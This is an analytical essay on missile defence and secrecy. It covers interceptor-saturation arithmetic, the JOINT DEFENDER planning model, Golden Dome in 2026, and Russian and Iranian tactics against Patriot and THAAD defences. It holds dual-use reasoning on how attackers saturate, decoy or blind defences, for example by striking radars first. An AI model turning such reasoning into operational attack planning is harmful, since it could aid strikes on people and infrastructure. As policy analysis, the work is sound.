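Each of the first eleven warheads has a 4% chance of getting through, and the twelfth meets no interceptor. An attacker who knows how many interceptors the defender has can therefore build exactly twelve warheads and be sure that at least one gets through.

Suppose the attacker knows only that the stock is either 44 or 88 interceptors, and thinks the two equally likely. If it fires twelve warheads, at least one is certain to get through the smaller stock, but the chance against the larger is only 39%, so the overall chance is about 70%. To be certain of success, the attacker needs 23 warheads. If the real stock is 44, secrecy has made it buy eleven more warheads than it needed.

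However, if the attacker builds all 23 missiles and fires them at a defender with 44 interceptors, about twelve warheads get through. An attacker who knew the defender had 44 might have fired only twelve missiles and landed one or two warheads. Keeping the number of interceptors secret protects the defender if the attacker gives up or cannot afford the larger force. Otherwise, it may leave the defender worse off, much as American fears about the Tallinn Line left the Soviet Union facing more warheads.

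Small uncertainties about the stock of interceptors help the defender very little. If the attacker can estimate the stock to within 10%, it knows that the defender has at most 48 interceptors, enough for twelve warheads. It then sends thirteen, one more than it would send if it knew the exact stock.

Decoys make it cheaper to saturate a defence. Suppose an attacker sends one warhead and 21 decoys that the defender cannot tell apart from it. If the defender engages only half of the 22 objects, and an engaged warhead has a 0.041 chance of surviving, the warhead gets through with probability ½ + ½ × 0.041, or about 52%. Firing two interceptors at each object, each with a 0.45 chance of missing, reduces this to 0.45², or about 20%, but the defender must see all 22 objects before it starts shooting. The defender therefore also has reason to hide its firing rule, which is easier to hide than its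 silos.

The assumption that interceptors fail independently favours the defender. As the American Physical Society's panel warns, firing more of them does not help if they share a design flaw or all aim at the wrong object. If the chance of such a common failure is one in ten, a single warhead gets through with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.041, or about 14%, and extra interceptors cannot bring this below 10%. An attacker who discovered the flaw would not need to saturate the defence.

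### Could a new missile power do this?

Sessler and colleagues concluded that any country able to deploy a long-range missile could also deploy countermeasures that would defeat the planned system. They analysed the full system, which the Pentagon expected to complete in 2010 at the earliest, and thought attackers could have their countermeasures ready before even its first phase. They used only published information, but said they could analyse the system in detail because the United States was close enough to deployment to have chosen its sensors and interceptors. They did not believe secret information would have changed their conclusions significantly, and expected any potential attacker to carry out a similar but more sophisticated study.

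They also argued that the attacker has a built-in advantage because the defender must commit first, has the technically harder task, and needs a system that works the first time it is used. This is consistent with the games in which a defender gains by committing first, because the defender in those games could randomize its placements, whereas a country cannot switch its kill vehicle's sensor from day to day.

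The study's weak point is its premise that a country's skill with countermeasures would match its skill with missiles, as a member of the panel described it in the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*. A country may be able to build a rocket and still fail to build decoys that work. American intelligence agencies, however, had judged in 1999 that new missile powers would probably have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles.

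North Korea has since tested at least four types of ICBM, but it has not demonstrated such countermeasures in a long-range test. In June 2024 it claimed to have tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but video of the flight suggests the test failed. This is only weak evidence against the premise, because a country could use a ground facility to test balloons that hide a warhead, and nobody would see them.

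In its revised 2025 report, the American Physical Society's panel considered the modest task of stopping one North Korean ICBM, or ten fired in quick succession. It judged that American capabilities are low and will probably stay low for the next 15 years. Only two of the 20 GMD tests used targets with the range of an ICBM. Testers timed every successful test so that the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When they included decoys, these were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor beforehand to use the difference. The defender in these tests knew the attacker's countermeasure, which is the reverse of the situation that Sessler and colleagues described.

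The Pentagon's own testing office is more favourable. It judges that GMD, when it can use all its planned sensors, has shown that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The panel partly agrees, accepting that the system may have some capability against the simplest threats. It disagrees mainly about how long an attacker's threats would stay that simple.

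The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, rejected the conclusion of the Society's earlier report, according to an article reproduced in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats*. The agency also argues for letting adversaries watch its tests, because the tests send a credible message about America's ability to defeat missiles and so make missiles less valuable to other countries. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* likewise argues that missile defence deters attacks and gives leaders time and options in a crisis.

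A defence can do this without being perfect. In the saturation example, an attacker with a single missile and no decoys has only a 4% chance of getting it through, so it cannot count on a small strike to frighten Washington into concessions. In its 2022 review, the Biden administration similarly justified missile defence as a way to prevent small coercive attacks and make attackers doubt they would succeed. The American Physical Society's study did not cover deterrence, so its technical findings don't refute this argument, but they do reveal a problem with it. If tests are meant to impress rivals, officials have a reason to avoid hard ones, and the panel thinks this has happened. A rival who knows the tests were easy has less reason to be impressed.

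### What secrecy was worth in JOINT DEFENDER

In the saturation example, the defender hides one number. JOINT DEFENDER, a planning model from the US Naval Postgraduate School, lets the defender hide several kinds of fact and calculates the value of hiding each one. It began in Diehl's master's thesis, *How to Optimize Joint Theater Ballistic Missile Defense* (2004), and Brown, Carlyle and colleagues developed it further in *A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense* (2005). US forces already had three tools for planning where to place interceptors against shorter-range missiles, but none accounted for the possibility that an enemy might see the interceptors and change its attack.

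The basic model is a Stackelberg game. The defender chooses where to put its ships and batteries and which interceptors to reserve for which possible attack. The attacker sees all of this and picks the most damaging set of launches. The defender therefore looks for the plan that solves

min over defence plans of max over attacks of Σ v × h × (1 − s),

where the sum covers every missile launched, v is the value of its target, h is the chance that it hits if nothing stops it, and s is the chance that the reserved interceptors stop it. Unlike the guard in the earlier two-site example, the defender cannot randomise. Brown and colleagues illustrate the result with two targets, two perfect interceptors and two perfect missiles. Whatever the defender does in full view, the attacker can destroy at least one target, for example by aiming both missiles at a target with one interceptor.

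They then applied the model to a hypothetical North Korean attack on twelve targets in South Korea and Japan. Three warships, a Patriot battery and a THAAD battery defended the targets. In the harder of the two scenarios, the attacker could fire up to ten missiles at each target. With no defence, the expected damage was 829.9, in units based on the value of the targets.

| What the attacker sees | Expected damage | Reduction from the row above |
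|---|---|---|
| Everything, including which interceptors the defender has reserved for which attack | 456.1 | |
| The positions of ships and batteries only | 394.4 | 61.7 |
| The positions of the land batteries only | 355.5 | 38.9 |
| Nothing | 152.2 | 203.3 |

Brown and colleagues value complete secrecy at 303.9 compared with full visibility, and at 242.2 compared with the case in which the attacker sees only positions.

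Two-thirds of the larger figure comes from the last row, which is also the least realistic, because North Korea would have to not know about any of the Patriot and THAAD batteries in the region.

The 61.7 for hiding the reserved interceptors is easier to obtain because a real commander does not have to assign interceptors until the attacking missiles are in the air, so an enemy cannot discover the assignments beforehand. In the easier scenario, with one missile per target, expected damage fell from 22.7 when the attacker saw everything to 1.0 when it saw only positions. Hiding the positions as well made no further difference.

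These figures are probably too favourable to the defender, because Brown and colleagues simplified the calculation. They let the attacker plan against the reserved interceptors it could see, and then let the defender reassign them. An attacker who expected the reassignment might have chosen a more damaging attack. They also note that the target values are arbitrary, so the comparisons between rows matter more than the numbers.

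Hiding the ships reduced the damage by 38.9, less than half of the 88.2 that the Patriot battery prevented even though the attacker could see it. The benefit of hiding the ships vanished when North Korea could move its missiles to unexpected launch sites. The damage was then 394.7, about the same as with visible ships. Real ships may also not stay hidden. Brown and colleagues end by citing a newspaper report that an American destroyer had begun missile-defence patrols in the Sea of Japan in October 2004.

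### Golden Dome in late 2026

Golden Dome is a much larger programme, and its officials have tried to say much less about it. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for a defence against ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China (Moric 2025, *Dome of Delusion*). In May 2025 he announced that he had chosen a design, which would cost $175 billion and be operating before the end of his term (Science News, *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*). In March 2026 the programme raised its cost estimate by $10 billion to speed up its space-based parts (Edwards 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*).

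On 17 September 2026, the Pentagon first explained in public how it would carry out the order. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Guetlein, the programme's director, described two stages. The first, due by 2028, will connect existing systems to defend against an attack by a "rogue" state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, will add technology that is not yet ready, such as directed-energy weapons. The first stage will therefore provide much less than the order required.

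The most ambitious component is interceptors in orbit. The Space Force has made 20 agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies and plans a first demonstration in 2028, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. The companies are competing for prizes, and all 12 have passed the first round of ground tests. Flight tests start in 2027, and each team that completes them will receive $126 million.

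The Pentagon still withholds the overall design and the number of interceptors, and it has refused the Congressional Budget Office's requests for briefings. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that when Guetlein announced the two stages, a spokesperson declined to add details, citing operational security. Guetlein had avoided the press for much the same reason.

The need for money has weakened this policy. In 2025 the Pentagon forbade officials to talk about the programme. By August 2026 Guetlein was publicly appealing to Congress for funding, according to *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026). The administration had asked for another $18 billion through a special budget bill, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that the bill was unlikely to pass. In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes,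 said that work was continuing with money from fiscal 2026. *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (DefenseScoop, 2026) attributes this to funds already committed.

Keeping the number of orbiting interceptors secret may not achieve much. The interceptors circle the earth, so only a few are near a given launch site at any moment. The American Physical Society's panel calculated that a defence against one North Korean Hwasong-15, whose engines burn for 289 seconds, would need at least 400 interceptors. A defence against one newer Hwasong-18 would need at least 1,600, because its engines burn for about 170 seconds, which leaves less time to reach it. Ten missiles launched together would require ten times as many. An attacker therefore needs to exhaust only the interceptors within reach, which it can do by launching several missiles at once from the same area. It can also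 track and count objects in orbit, although decoy satellites might make the count unreliable.

### Russian and Chinese weapons

Russia has announced several weapons designed to get past American missile defences. They include a large ICBM called Sarmat that can carry many warheads and decoys, a gliding warhead that manoeuvres at very high speed, a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik and a nuclear-powered underwater drone called Poseidon. China reportedly tested a gliding weapon on an orbital path in 2021, and appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos.

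All of these predate Golden Dome. The American Physical Society says that major weapons take a decade or more to develop and deploy, so nothing in service in 2026 can have started as a reply to an order signed in January 2025. The panel connects the weapons to earlier American programmes, which had no fixed limit after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. This connection is uncertain in China's case. The US Defense Department says that China justifies its gliding weapons and decoys by pointing to missile defences, but China might have wanted them anyway, and the silos may be meant to help its missiles survive an American first strike. It is still unclear how the two countries will respond to Golden Dome itself, a question that a Congressional Research Service report of 4 November raised for lawmakers.

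For many years the United States said that its missile defences were not aimed at Russia or China. Trachtenberg, who supports a stronger defence, writes in *Defending America* (2025) that the Obama administration kept to this position because it believed both countries would become less hostile. A supporter can argue that restraint did not prevent the new weapons. But Russian and Chinese planners could also see what the United States was building. The Navy planned to have 60 ships able to fire missile-defence interceptors by the end of fiscal 2023, and one new type of interceptor might be able to stop an ICBM. James Miller, a former Pentagon official, warned that both countries would have to expect hundreds of these interceptors by 2025 to 2030. China had 112 mobile ICBMs in 2023. A Chinese planner who calculated how many missiles it would take to saturate such a defence would probably have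 asked for more, whatever American officials said about their intentions.

The older weapons would also be useful against Golden Dome. An underwater drone, for example, is not one of the three kinds of missile that the president's order names.

### How long a missile defence can keep a secret

The operators of a missile defence have to keep its secrets for as long as it is in service, which may be decades. GMD's first interceptors went into their silos under a 2004 deadline, and the existing 44 will remain the core of the system for most of the next decade. If a rival has a 5% chance each year of learning a particular fact about the system, the chance that the fact is still secret after 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

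Some facts about a missile defence cannot stay secret. Satellites can photograph the silos, and budgets reveal the approximate number of interceptors, as they do for THAAD. For GMD's next type of interceptor, for instance, the Pentagon plans to deploy 21 and use 10 for testing, at a total cost of $18 billion. The kind of sensor became public early enough for Sessler and colleagues to analyse it ten years before the full system was due. Much of the same information will be available about the first stage of Golden Dome, because it consists mainly of existing systems.

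Details of how the defence picks out a warhead have stayed secret longer. In 2010 Congress asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, to study the problem, and the Missile Defense Agency released a summary seven years later. The American Physical Society's panel reports that it is still not publicly known whether any test has used a tumbling warhead, which would be harder for the sensors to recognise. The kill vehicle's stored description of its target is probably the closest thing the system has to a cryptographic key, since engineers can rewrite it without building a new radar. But new software cannot detect differences between warheads and decoys that the sensors cannot measure, and balloons can remove most of the differences.

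JASON recommended letting critics see such details while keeping them from adversaries. It said the agency should give government laboratories and academic groups full inside knowledge so that they could review the programme and act as attackers. GMD's history supports this advice. To meet the 2004 deadline, the Bush administration exempted GMD from the normal rule of testing a weapon before buying it, and defence officials later acknowledged that weak oversight had contributed to serious design faults. The Pentagon's refusal to brief the Congressional Budget Office about Golden Dome repeats part of that mistake. Budget analysts with security clearances could examine the design and the number of interceptors without publishing either.

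## Missile and air defence in Ukraine and the Middle East, 2024 to 2026

GMD's crews have never had to stop a real attack. Ukrainian crews have fired Patriot interceptors at Russian missiles since 2023, and Iran has repeatedly attacked Israeli and American defences since April 2024. Russia and Iran could see much of what got through and change their missiles or tactics before the next raid. By the summer of 2026 both seemed to be getting more missiles through. They may have learned how to beat the defences, but the defenders were also running out of interceptors.

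### Russia's modified missiles

The Patriot is Ukraine's only system for stopping ballistic missiles such as the Iskander-M, the main type that Russia launches from the ground. Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) reports that the PAC-3, Ukraine's best interceptor, has to collide with the warhead, and that crews sometimes have only seconds for the final engagement. The Patriot's software predicts where the two will meet. The War Zone's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* reports that Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, said in May 2025 that missiles which manoeuvre in flight make this prediction harder, and that the modified missiles also carried radar decoys.

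In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Russia had probably modified both the Iskander-M and the Kinzhal, a related air-launched missile. The missiles start on a normal path, then dive steeply or swerve near the target. Balachuk's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025) quotes the newspaper as reporting that Ukraine intercepted 37% of Russia's ballistic missiles in August 2025 and 6% in September, although Russia launched fewer in September. The earlier month is August, as the Financial Times wrote, although some outlets, including UNN, give July. The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses* also gives August, and traces the figures to Ukrainian Air Force data compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience, a London research group.

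The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had already given a similar explanation in an inspector general's report of August 2025, in a passage that The War Zone reproduces. The agency said that Ukraine had struggled to use its Patriots consistently because Russian missiles could now change trajectory and manoeuvre. On 28 June, for example, Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles. On 9 July it "shot down or suppressed" seven of 13 missiles.

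Neither account shows that Russian engineers designed the changes by studying the Patriot. *Iskander*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a 2019 Russian engineering article that described the missile as constantly changing its trajectory. The first Patriots reached Ukraine four years later. Russia may have refined an ability it already had, or used it more often after seeing how the Patriots performed.

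### A fall that rests on two missiles

The 6% figure for September depends on very few interceptions. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol IX*, counts 188 cruise and ballistic missiles that month, of which a fifth, or about 38, were ballistic. His figures for October imply that September's ballistic total was about 32. At a 6% rate, Ukraine stopped roughly two under either estimate. A single night like 9 July 2025, when Ukraine says it shot down all eight Iskanders that Russia fired, would have raised September's rate to about 23%.

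Ukraine's figures for that July raid also complicate the DIA's account. Litnarovych's *Russia’s New Iskander Missiles Can Outsmart Patriot Defenses, US Intel Warns* reports Ukraine's claim that Russia fired eight Iskanders that night along with some S-300s, air-defence missiles that Russia also uses against ground targets. The S-300s could explain why the DIA counted 13 missiles, but the DIA still credits Ukraine with one interception fewer than Ukraine claims. The cities Russia attacked on 28 June, such as Zaporizhzhia and Mykolaiv, are close to the front, where Patriot batteries have difficulty protecting them. The low interception figure for that night may therefore owe more to Russia's choice of targets than to its missiles' manoeuvres.

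RUSI found that Ukraine's interception rate varied widely between attacks throughout the war. By 24 October 2025 Russia had fired 939 Iskanders and Kinzhals in 345 attacks, and Ukraine had intercepted 227, or 24%. It intercepted none in 273 of the attacks, and all or most in 18. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular night. From June to September 2025, Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of 50 attacks. September's poor result could be partly luck. If that month's missiles came in ten attacks with those same odds, there would be about an 18% chance that at least nine of the ten would pass without an interception.

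The autumn drop in Ukraine's interception rate also looks less dramatic against its earlier record, because it returned the rate to roughly its level before the summer. RUSI reports that the rate in areas with Patriots had already dropped to about 15% in 2024. In the first months of 2025 Ukraine stopped 20 of 128 missiles, or 16%. The rate rose to 37% from June to September and then fell to 18% in the first 24 days of October.

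RUSI still takes the reports of a better missile seriously and considers three possible causes. One is that Russia may fire the Iskander on a higher path, so that it comes down faster. The aerodynamic force available for a turn grows with ½ρv², where ρ is air density and v is the missile's speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the force. A higher path also shortens the missile's range, which would fit Russia's recent attacks on training grounds near the front. However, the PAC-3 interceptor has hit much faster targets in tests, though Ukraine's older PAC-2 interceptors may cope less well.

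Better decoys are another possibility. The Iskander can release six of them, and new software might help them deceive the PAC-3's own radar. Russia would probably need to know something about how the interceptor processes signals to write that software, so this would be the clearest case of an attacker exploiting knowledge of a defence. RUSI found no concrete evidence for this explanation beyond reports that Russia had updated the missile's software. It found larger salvos the least convincing explanation, since Ukraine had sometimes done better against larger groups of Iskanders.

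CSIS's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos*, a statistical study of earlier attacks, also found that the type of missile mattered more than the number. It covers launches from September 2022 to October 2024, in which Ukraine neutralised 84% of all missiles and drones. Speed and type predicted the result best. The number launched in a day had a small but significant association with the result, mainly in attacks of more than 150, while the number of different models launched that day had no significant association. The data do not include where missiles were heading or whether they arrived together, so the study cannot rule out an advantage from well-timed mixed salvos. It also ends before the reported modification.

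### Ukraine's empty launchers in 2026

The figures for 2026 come from Ukrainian officials, except for the launch estimate in the last row. Several rows include fast cruise missiles such as the Zircon as well as ballistic missiles.

| Raid or period in 2026 | Missiles fired | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 January | 18 | 2 |
| Another raid in January | 18 | 14 |
| 2 June | 41 | 11 |
| 15 June | 40 | 20 |
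| 5–6 July | 29 | 0 |
| 1 August | 27 | 1 |
| 5 August | 28 | 0 |
| September to 24 November | about 331 | 26 |

In one of the two January raids, Russia attacked several cities, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Chart of the week* (2026). In the other, Ukraine shot down 14 missiles that Ihnat said had been heading for Kyiv, as Tiền Phong's *Quan chức Ukraine nói hệ thống Patriot bắn hạ 14 tên lửa* reports. Russia is very unlikely to have redesigned its missiles between the raids, but Kyiv has Patriots, which most Ukrainian cities lack.

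Russia appears to plan its attacks around Ukraine's defences. *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show*, a Bloomberg analysis in The Straits Times, describes two Russian methods. Russia sends fewer than ten ballistic missiles at places without advanced defences. Against Kyiv, it first sends drones and cruise missiles to occupy the defenders, then a dozen or more Iskanders. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol X*, cites a report that Russia also times its raids using information it gathers on where Ukraine's air-defence systems are and how long they take to reload. Learning the defenders' posture in this way helps an attacker even if it doesn't modify its missiles.

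In the summer the supply of interceptors became the main problem. Bloomberg found that interception rates tended to improve around the times President Zelensky announced new Patriot deliveries. After the raid of 1 August he wrote that, because it had no Patriot interceptors, Ukraine had stopped only one missile, according to Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in an attack four days later, all 24 ballistic missiles and four hypersonic missiles struck their targets.

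The shortage continued into the autumn. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was holding up about 60 interceptors, including some that European countries had already paid for. Zelensky said Ukraine was getting 12 interceptors a month, about a quarter of what it received under President Biden. Sources told the Financial Times that nearly every ballistic missile reaches its target when the launchers are empty.

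An interception rate cannot by itself distinguish an empty launcher from a missile that evades interceptors. Write r for the interception rate, f for the share of incoming missiles that crews fire at, and h for the chance of stopping a missile once they have fired. Then

r = f × h.

Suppose crews fire at half of the missiles and stop 74% of those. The overall interception rate is then 37%, as in August 2025. It could fall to 8% because crews have interceptors for only 11% of the missiles, or because Russia's changes mean crews stop only 16% of the missiles they fire at. The published figures would be the same in both cases.

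Rationing interceptors can also lower h. Litnarovych and Frolova report in *How Ukraine Uses One Patriot Missile Per Target to Stop Russian Ballistics* that crews have started to fire a single Patriot interceptor at each target because of the shortage. That leaves no second interceptor if the first one misses, so h can fall even if Russia's missiles have not changed. The best evidence of Russian learning would therefore be a fall in hits per interceptor fired. Ukraine and the Pentagon have the records needed to measure this but don't publish them.

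Depletion is the better explanation for the second half of 2026 because Ukrainian officials, Bloomberg's data and the delivery figures all support it. The case for a modified missile is stronger for 2025 and rests on what American, Ukrainian and other Western officials saw in the missiles' flight, as well as on the interception rate.

### Iran's attacks from 2024 to 2026

Iran's first direct attack on Israel, in April 2024, used more than 300 drones and missiles. The drones took hours to arrive, which gave Israel, the United States and their partners time to prepare. Israel said that 99% of the weapons failed to get through. Iran could have learned how much warning the drones gave and which of its missiles the defenders stopped most easily.

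In October 2024 Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel. These missiles arrive within minutes, and Iran sent no slow drones ahead of them. Dozens hit the area around Israel's Nevatim air base. Israel displayed the remains of a Kheibar Shekan, a newer Iranian missile. Iran had fixed the main weakness of its April attack, though it may also have wanted to do more damage the second time.

The twelve-day war of June 2025 was different because Israel attacked first and hunted Iranian launchers from the air. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and could have learned how fast a long campaign uses up interceptors, since American crews fired many of their THAAD missiles to defend Israel. It also learned how exposed its own launch crews were.

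When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, Iran responded by targeting radars. International Business Times' *Iran Hit US Radars First, Then Hangars and Troop Housing* summarises two investigations, by the Associated Press and the Wall Street Journal, based on satellite images. Within two days, Iranian strikes had destroyed the protective covers around American radars in Kuwait and Bahrain and hit portable radars in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. The radar in Jordan, reportedly destroyed, was one of the scarce THAAD radars and cost about half a billion dollars. Iran also badly damaged a $1.1 billion radar in Qatar.

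Over the rest of the first month Iran concentrated on bases with aircraft, and later it increasingly struck housing for American troops. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that by early April Iran had also hit satellite-communication equipment. This order of attack is the best evidence that Iran planned against a known defence. To hit so many radars within two days, Iran must have known their positions before the war or found them very quickly. It also chose the parts that its enemies would find hardest to replace. How it chose them can only be inferred, because no Iranian planning document is public.

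A shaky ceasefire began in April, but Iran hit another early-warning radar in Bahrain on 11 June, and heavier fighting resumed in July. By then Iran was relying more on the Kheibar Shekan missile. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran using cheap, accurate missiles to evade Middle East's air defenses*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, gives its range as at least 1,400 km. Crews can store it with its solid fuel inside and load it quickly onto a truck, so they spend less time exposed to aircraft. Some versions have small engines in the nose that let the warhead adjust course as it approaches the target at about 10,000 km an hour.

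American officials told the Journal that Iran varied the missiles' paths, manoeuvres and speeds, and launched them alongside fast drones and simpler missiles. Over five days it sent waves of drones and missiles at three bases in Jordan, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran adapted attacks on US bases in Middle East*. On 17 July a missile killed American soldiers in their quarters there. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said American forces had shot down almost all the missiles but "one leaked through".

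Iran's state broadcaster makes much larger claims. Press TV's *How Iran’s two-week retaliatory strikes exposed cracks in US military architecture* (2026) describes a methodical campaign that degraded American power. American officials had reason to play down their losses. They said they had stopped every missile in an Iranian "surprise attack" on 28 July, but Xinhua's *US forces intercepted Iran's "surprise attack" on American forces in Middle East* (2026) cites a report that Iran fired no more than four.

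Iran was still attacking radars in mid-November, when it sent drones at two in Bahrain, apparently doing little or no damage. According to Gulf News' *Fact check*, Iran claimed to have hit another radar on 17 November. The US military called that claim false and said it had intercepted the drones. The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 261* cites a US intelligence estimate that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles, so a lack of missiles probably doesn't explain why these raids were so small.

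### Why more Iranian missiles may have got through

In July, analysts gave the Financial Times several reasons besides learning for Iran's results, in an article that The Irish Times republished, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Iran learned to evade interceptors | Each interceptor misses more often, even against missile types that Iran has used before |
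| The defenders were short of interceptors | Crews let more missiles pass or fire fewer interceptors at each one, but each interceptor hits as often as before |
| Iran used newer missiles | Only the newer types do better, and they also land closer to undefended targets |
| Iran had damaged the radars | More missiles get through near the damaged radars, and fewer after repairs |
| Russia supplied intelligence | Iran hits equipment soon after it moves, in places Iran could not have watched itself |
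| Israel had left the fighting | Iran launches more missiles, or times them better, from areas that Israel used to patrol |

Jeffrey Lewis, a missile expert at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought the Americans might be shooting at fewer missiles while Iran fired more accurate ones. The Associated Press estimated that the American stock of Patriot interceptors had fallen by at least 65%. A source told the New York Times that nearly 1,700 were left, so American launchers, unlike Ukraine's, were not empty. But the Americans might still have let some missiles through to save interceptors. Iran's switch to newer missiles would explain the better accuracy, because its older types, which descend from Soviet and North Korean designs, often miss by a wide margin.

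Israel's absence probably affected how Iran launched its missiles more than what happened to them in flight. In March and April, Israeli and American aircraft waited above launch areas and blocked the entrances to underground bases. Nicole Grajewski of the French Institute of International Relations said crews in July no longer had to "scramble launchers around". Analysts thought the missiles that hit Jordan came from near Tabriz, in a region where Israel had been active earlier. Crews under less pressure could also coordinate drones and missiles more carefully.

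The damage to radars was connected to Iran's learning. Iran probably chose the radars because it understood what the defence depended on, and Grajewski thought it was benefiting from the damage months later. Iran's use of newer missiles may also have been connected to learning, if it selected them after seeing older ones fail. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, attributed the results to an "accumulation of factors".

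It is harder to establish that attackers have learned to evade interceptors in the last seconds of flight. Fabian Hinz, an independent missile expert, told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had seen which manoeuvres worked best and that every use in combat provides some data. But the effect of a manoeuvre can be hard to detect from a few raids. Suppose a new manoeuvre raises the share of missiles that get through from 60% to 80%. An attacker who knows only how many got through would need to fire about 80 missiles with the manoeuvre and 80 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The attacker would need even more missiles if raids had all-or-nothing results, as seen in Ukraine. Iran could learn faster from radar data on each flight, or from Russia, which fired 126 ballistic missiles at Ukraine in July 2026 alone, according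 to EUISS (2026).

Iran therefore seems to have learned most about posture, especially the positions of radars, aircraft and troops. Public evidence that it also learned how to defeat the interceptors is much weaker. American officials said they were still stopping most Kheibar Shekan missiles in July.

### Satellites, AI and hidden launch sites

A large radar in Bahrain had stood on the same hill for years, so Iran did not need new technology to find it. Satellites are more useful for finding equipment that moves and for checking whether an attack worked. The Associated Press used images from several satellite providers to confirm damage at 26 bases and other sites, and the Wall Street Journal identified 274 damaged structures. If journalists can do this from outside the region, it is difficult to hide the damage from a government that has its own satellites or a helpful ally. The Irish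 Times reports that Iran received intelligence from Russia, but not which targets that intelligence helped to find.

Iran's Houthi allies may have used commercial satellite images. In April 2025 the US State Department accused Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, of supporting Houthi attacks on American interests with its images. The company denied it.

The clearest public account of AI in this kind of search comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. In February 2024 she told Bloomberg that machine-learning software had helped to find targets in the Middle East, including rocket launchers in Yemen. She said people checked the software's suggestions. Software can search more images than analysts can, which shortens the time between a photograph and an attack. A mobile launcher or radar must then move more often to keep its position secret.

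Iran is trying to build similar abilities. According to a Washington Institute analysis summarised in Gândul's *Cum încearcă Iranul să-și reconstruiască armata și infrastructura*, Iranian officials are using AI, cyber operations and space systems to support surveillance and command. This does not show that AI chose any of the targets Iran hit in 2026.

Iranian crews also tried to hide their launch sites. Lewis noticed that Iran had begun blurring the landscape more heavily in its launch videos, which made it harder for outsiders to tell where they were filmed. The crews seemed to drive farther from their underground bases before firing. They appeared to have stopped burning off vegetation at a site beforehand, a habit that had revealed where they planned to launch. But they launched in daylight more often, which suggests they felt safer from aircraft than they had in the spring.

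Iranian writers see the same problem in their country's air defence. Tabnak's *پدافند ایران بعد از جنگ چه چیزی را باید عوض کند؟* argues that an enemy will probably find a radar that stays on for long, while turning it off leaves part of the sky unwatched. It recommends combining mobile radars with cameras and passive sensors, which emit no signal, so that the network can survive the loss of any one of them.

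### How the defenders adapted

Ukraine sends data on its Patriot engagements to the Pentagon and to American manufacturers, who use it to update the system. Officials told the Financial Times that these updates often lagged behind Russia's changes. The defender also has to notice each change. A Western official said the first sign of the modified missiles was a drop in interceptions, so missiles were already getting through by then.

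US Central Command kept adjusting the positions and posture of its air-defence systems as the threat from Iranian attacks changed, according to a Pentagon report summarised in il Giornale's *Logistica, difesa delle basi, flessibilità*. The bases could not move, and their commanders had done little to protect what was on them. Aircraft stood in rows beside the runways without protective walls, and no one had tried to spread them out. Command centres were seldom in bunkers. Iran could see both weaknesses from above, and the Americans could have fixed them without more interceptors.

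Ukraine has used decoys to make Russia waste missiles. In 2022 an official told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten cruise missiles. Ukraine is now also trying to destroy Russian launchers before they fire. The Associated Press reports that Zelensky asked for permission to use Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite communications network, to guide attacks inside Russia.

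Governments have also tried to keep attackers from learning the results of their attacks. During the June 2025 war, Israel's military censor required journalists to get approval before publishing where missiles had landed. Ukraine restricts reports of damage because precise information could help Russia plan its next raid, as Welsch explains. An image of a crater beside a power station can show an attacker how far to correct its aim. These restrictions are most useful in the hours before a satellite can take a clear picture, or when the damage is invisible from above.

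Keeping interception rates secret is harder to justify. Ukraine used to claim that it had shot down everything, until its commander-in-chief disclosed in August 2024 that it had stopped 43% of Russian missiles, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine discloses for the first time real missile interception rates* (2024). In the autumn of 2026 the air force published how many ballistic and hypersonic missiles it had intercepted but not how many Russia had launched. Russia knew how many it had launched, so it could calculate the rate from Ukraine's figures. Ukraine's allies and the public had to rely on an outside estimate of 8%, although such a low rate was Ukraine's strongest argument for more interceptors.

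## Whether hiding a design makes software safer

Software companies face a choice much like the Ukrainian air force's decision about its interception rates, because hiding information from attackers also hides it from people who could help. A company that explains how its product works shows criminals where to look for flaws, but it also helps independent researchers, who may find a flaw first and report it, and lets customers judge the risk for themselves.

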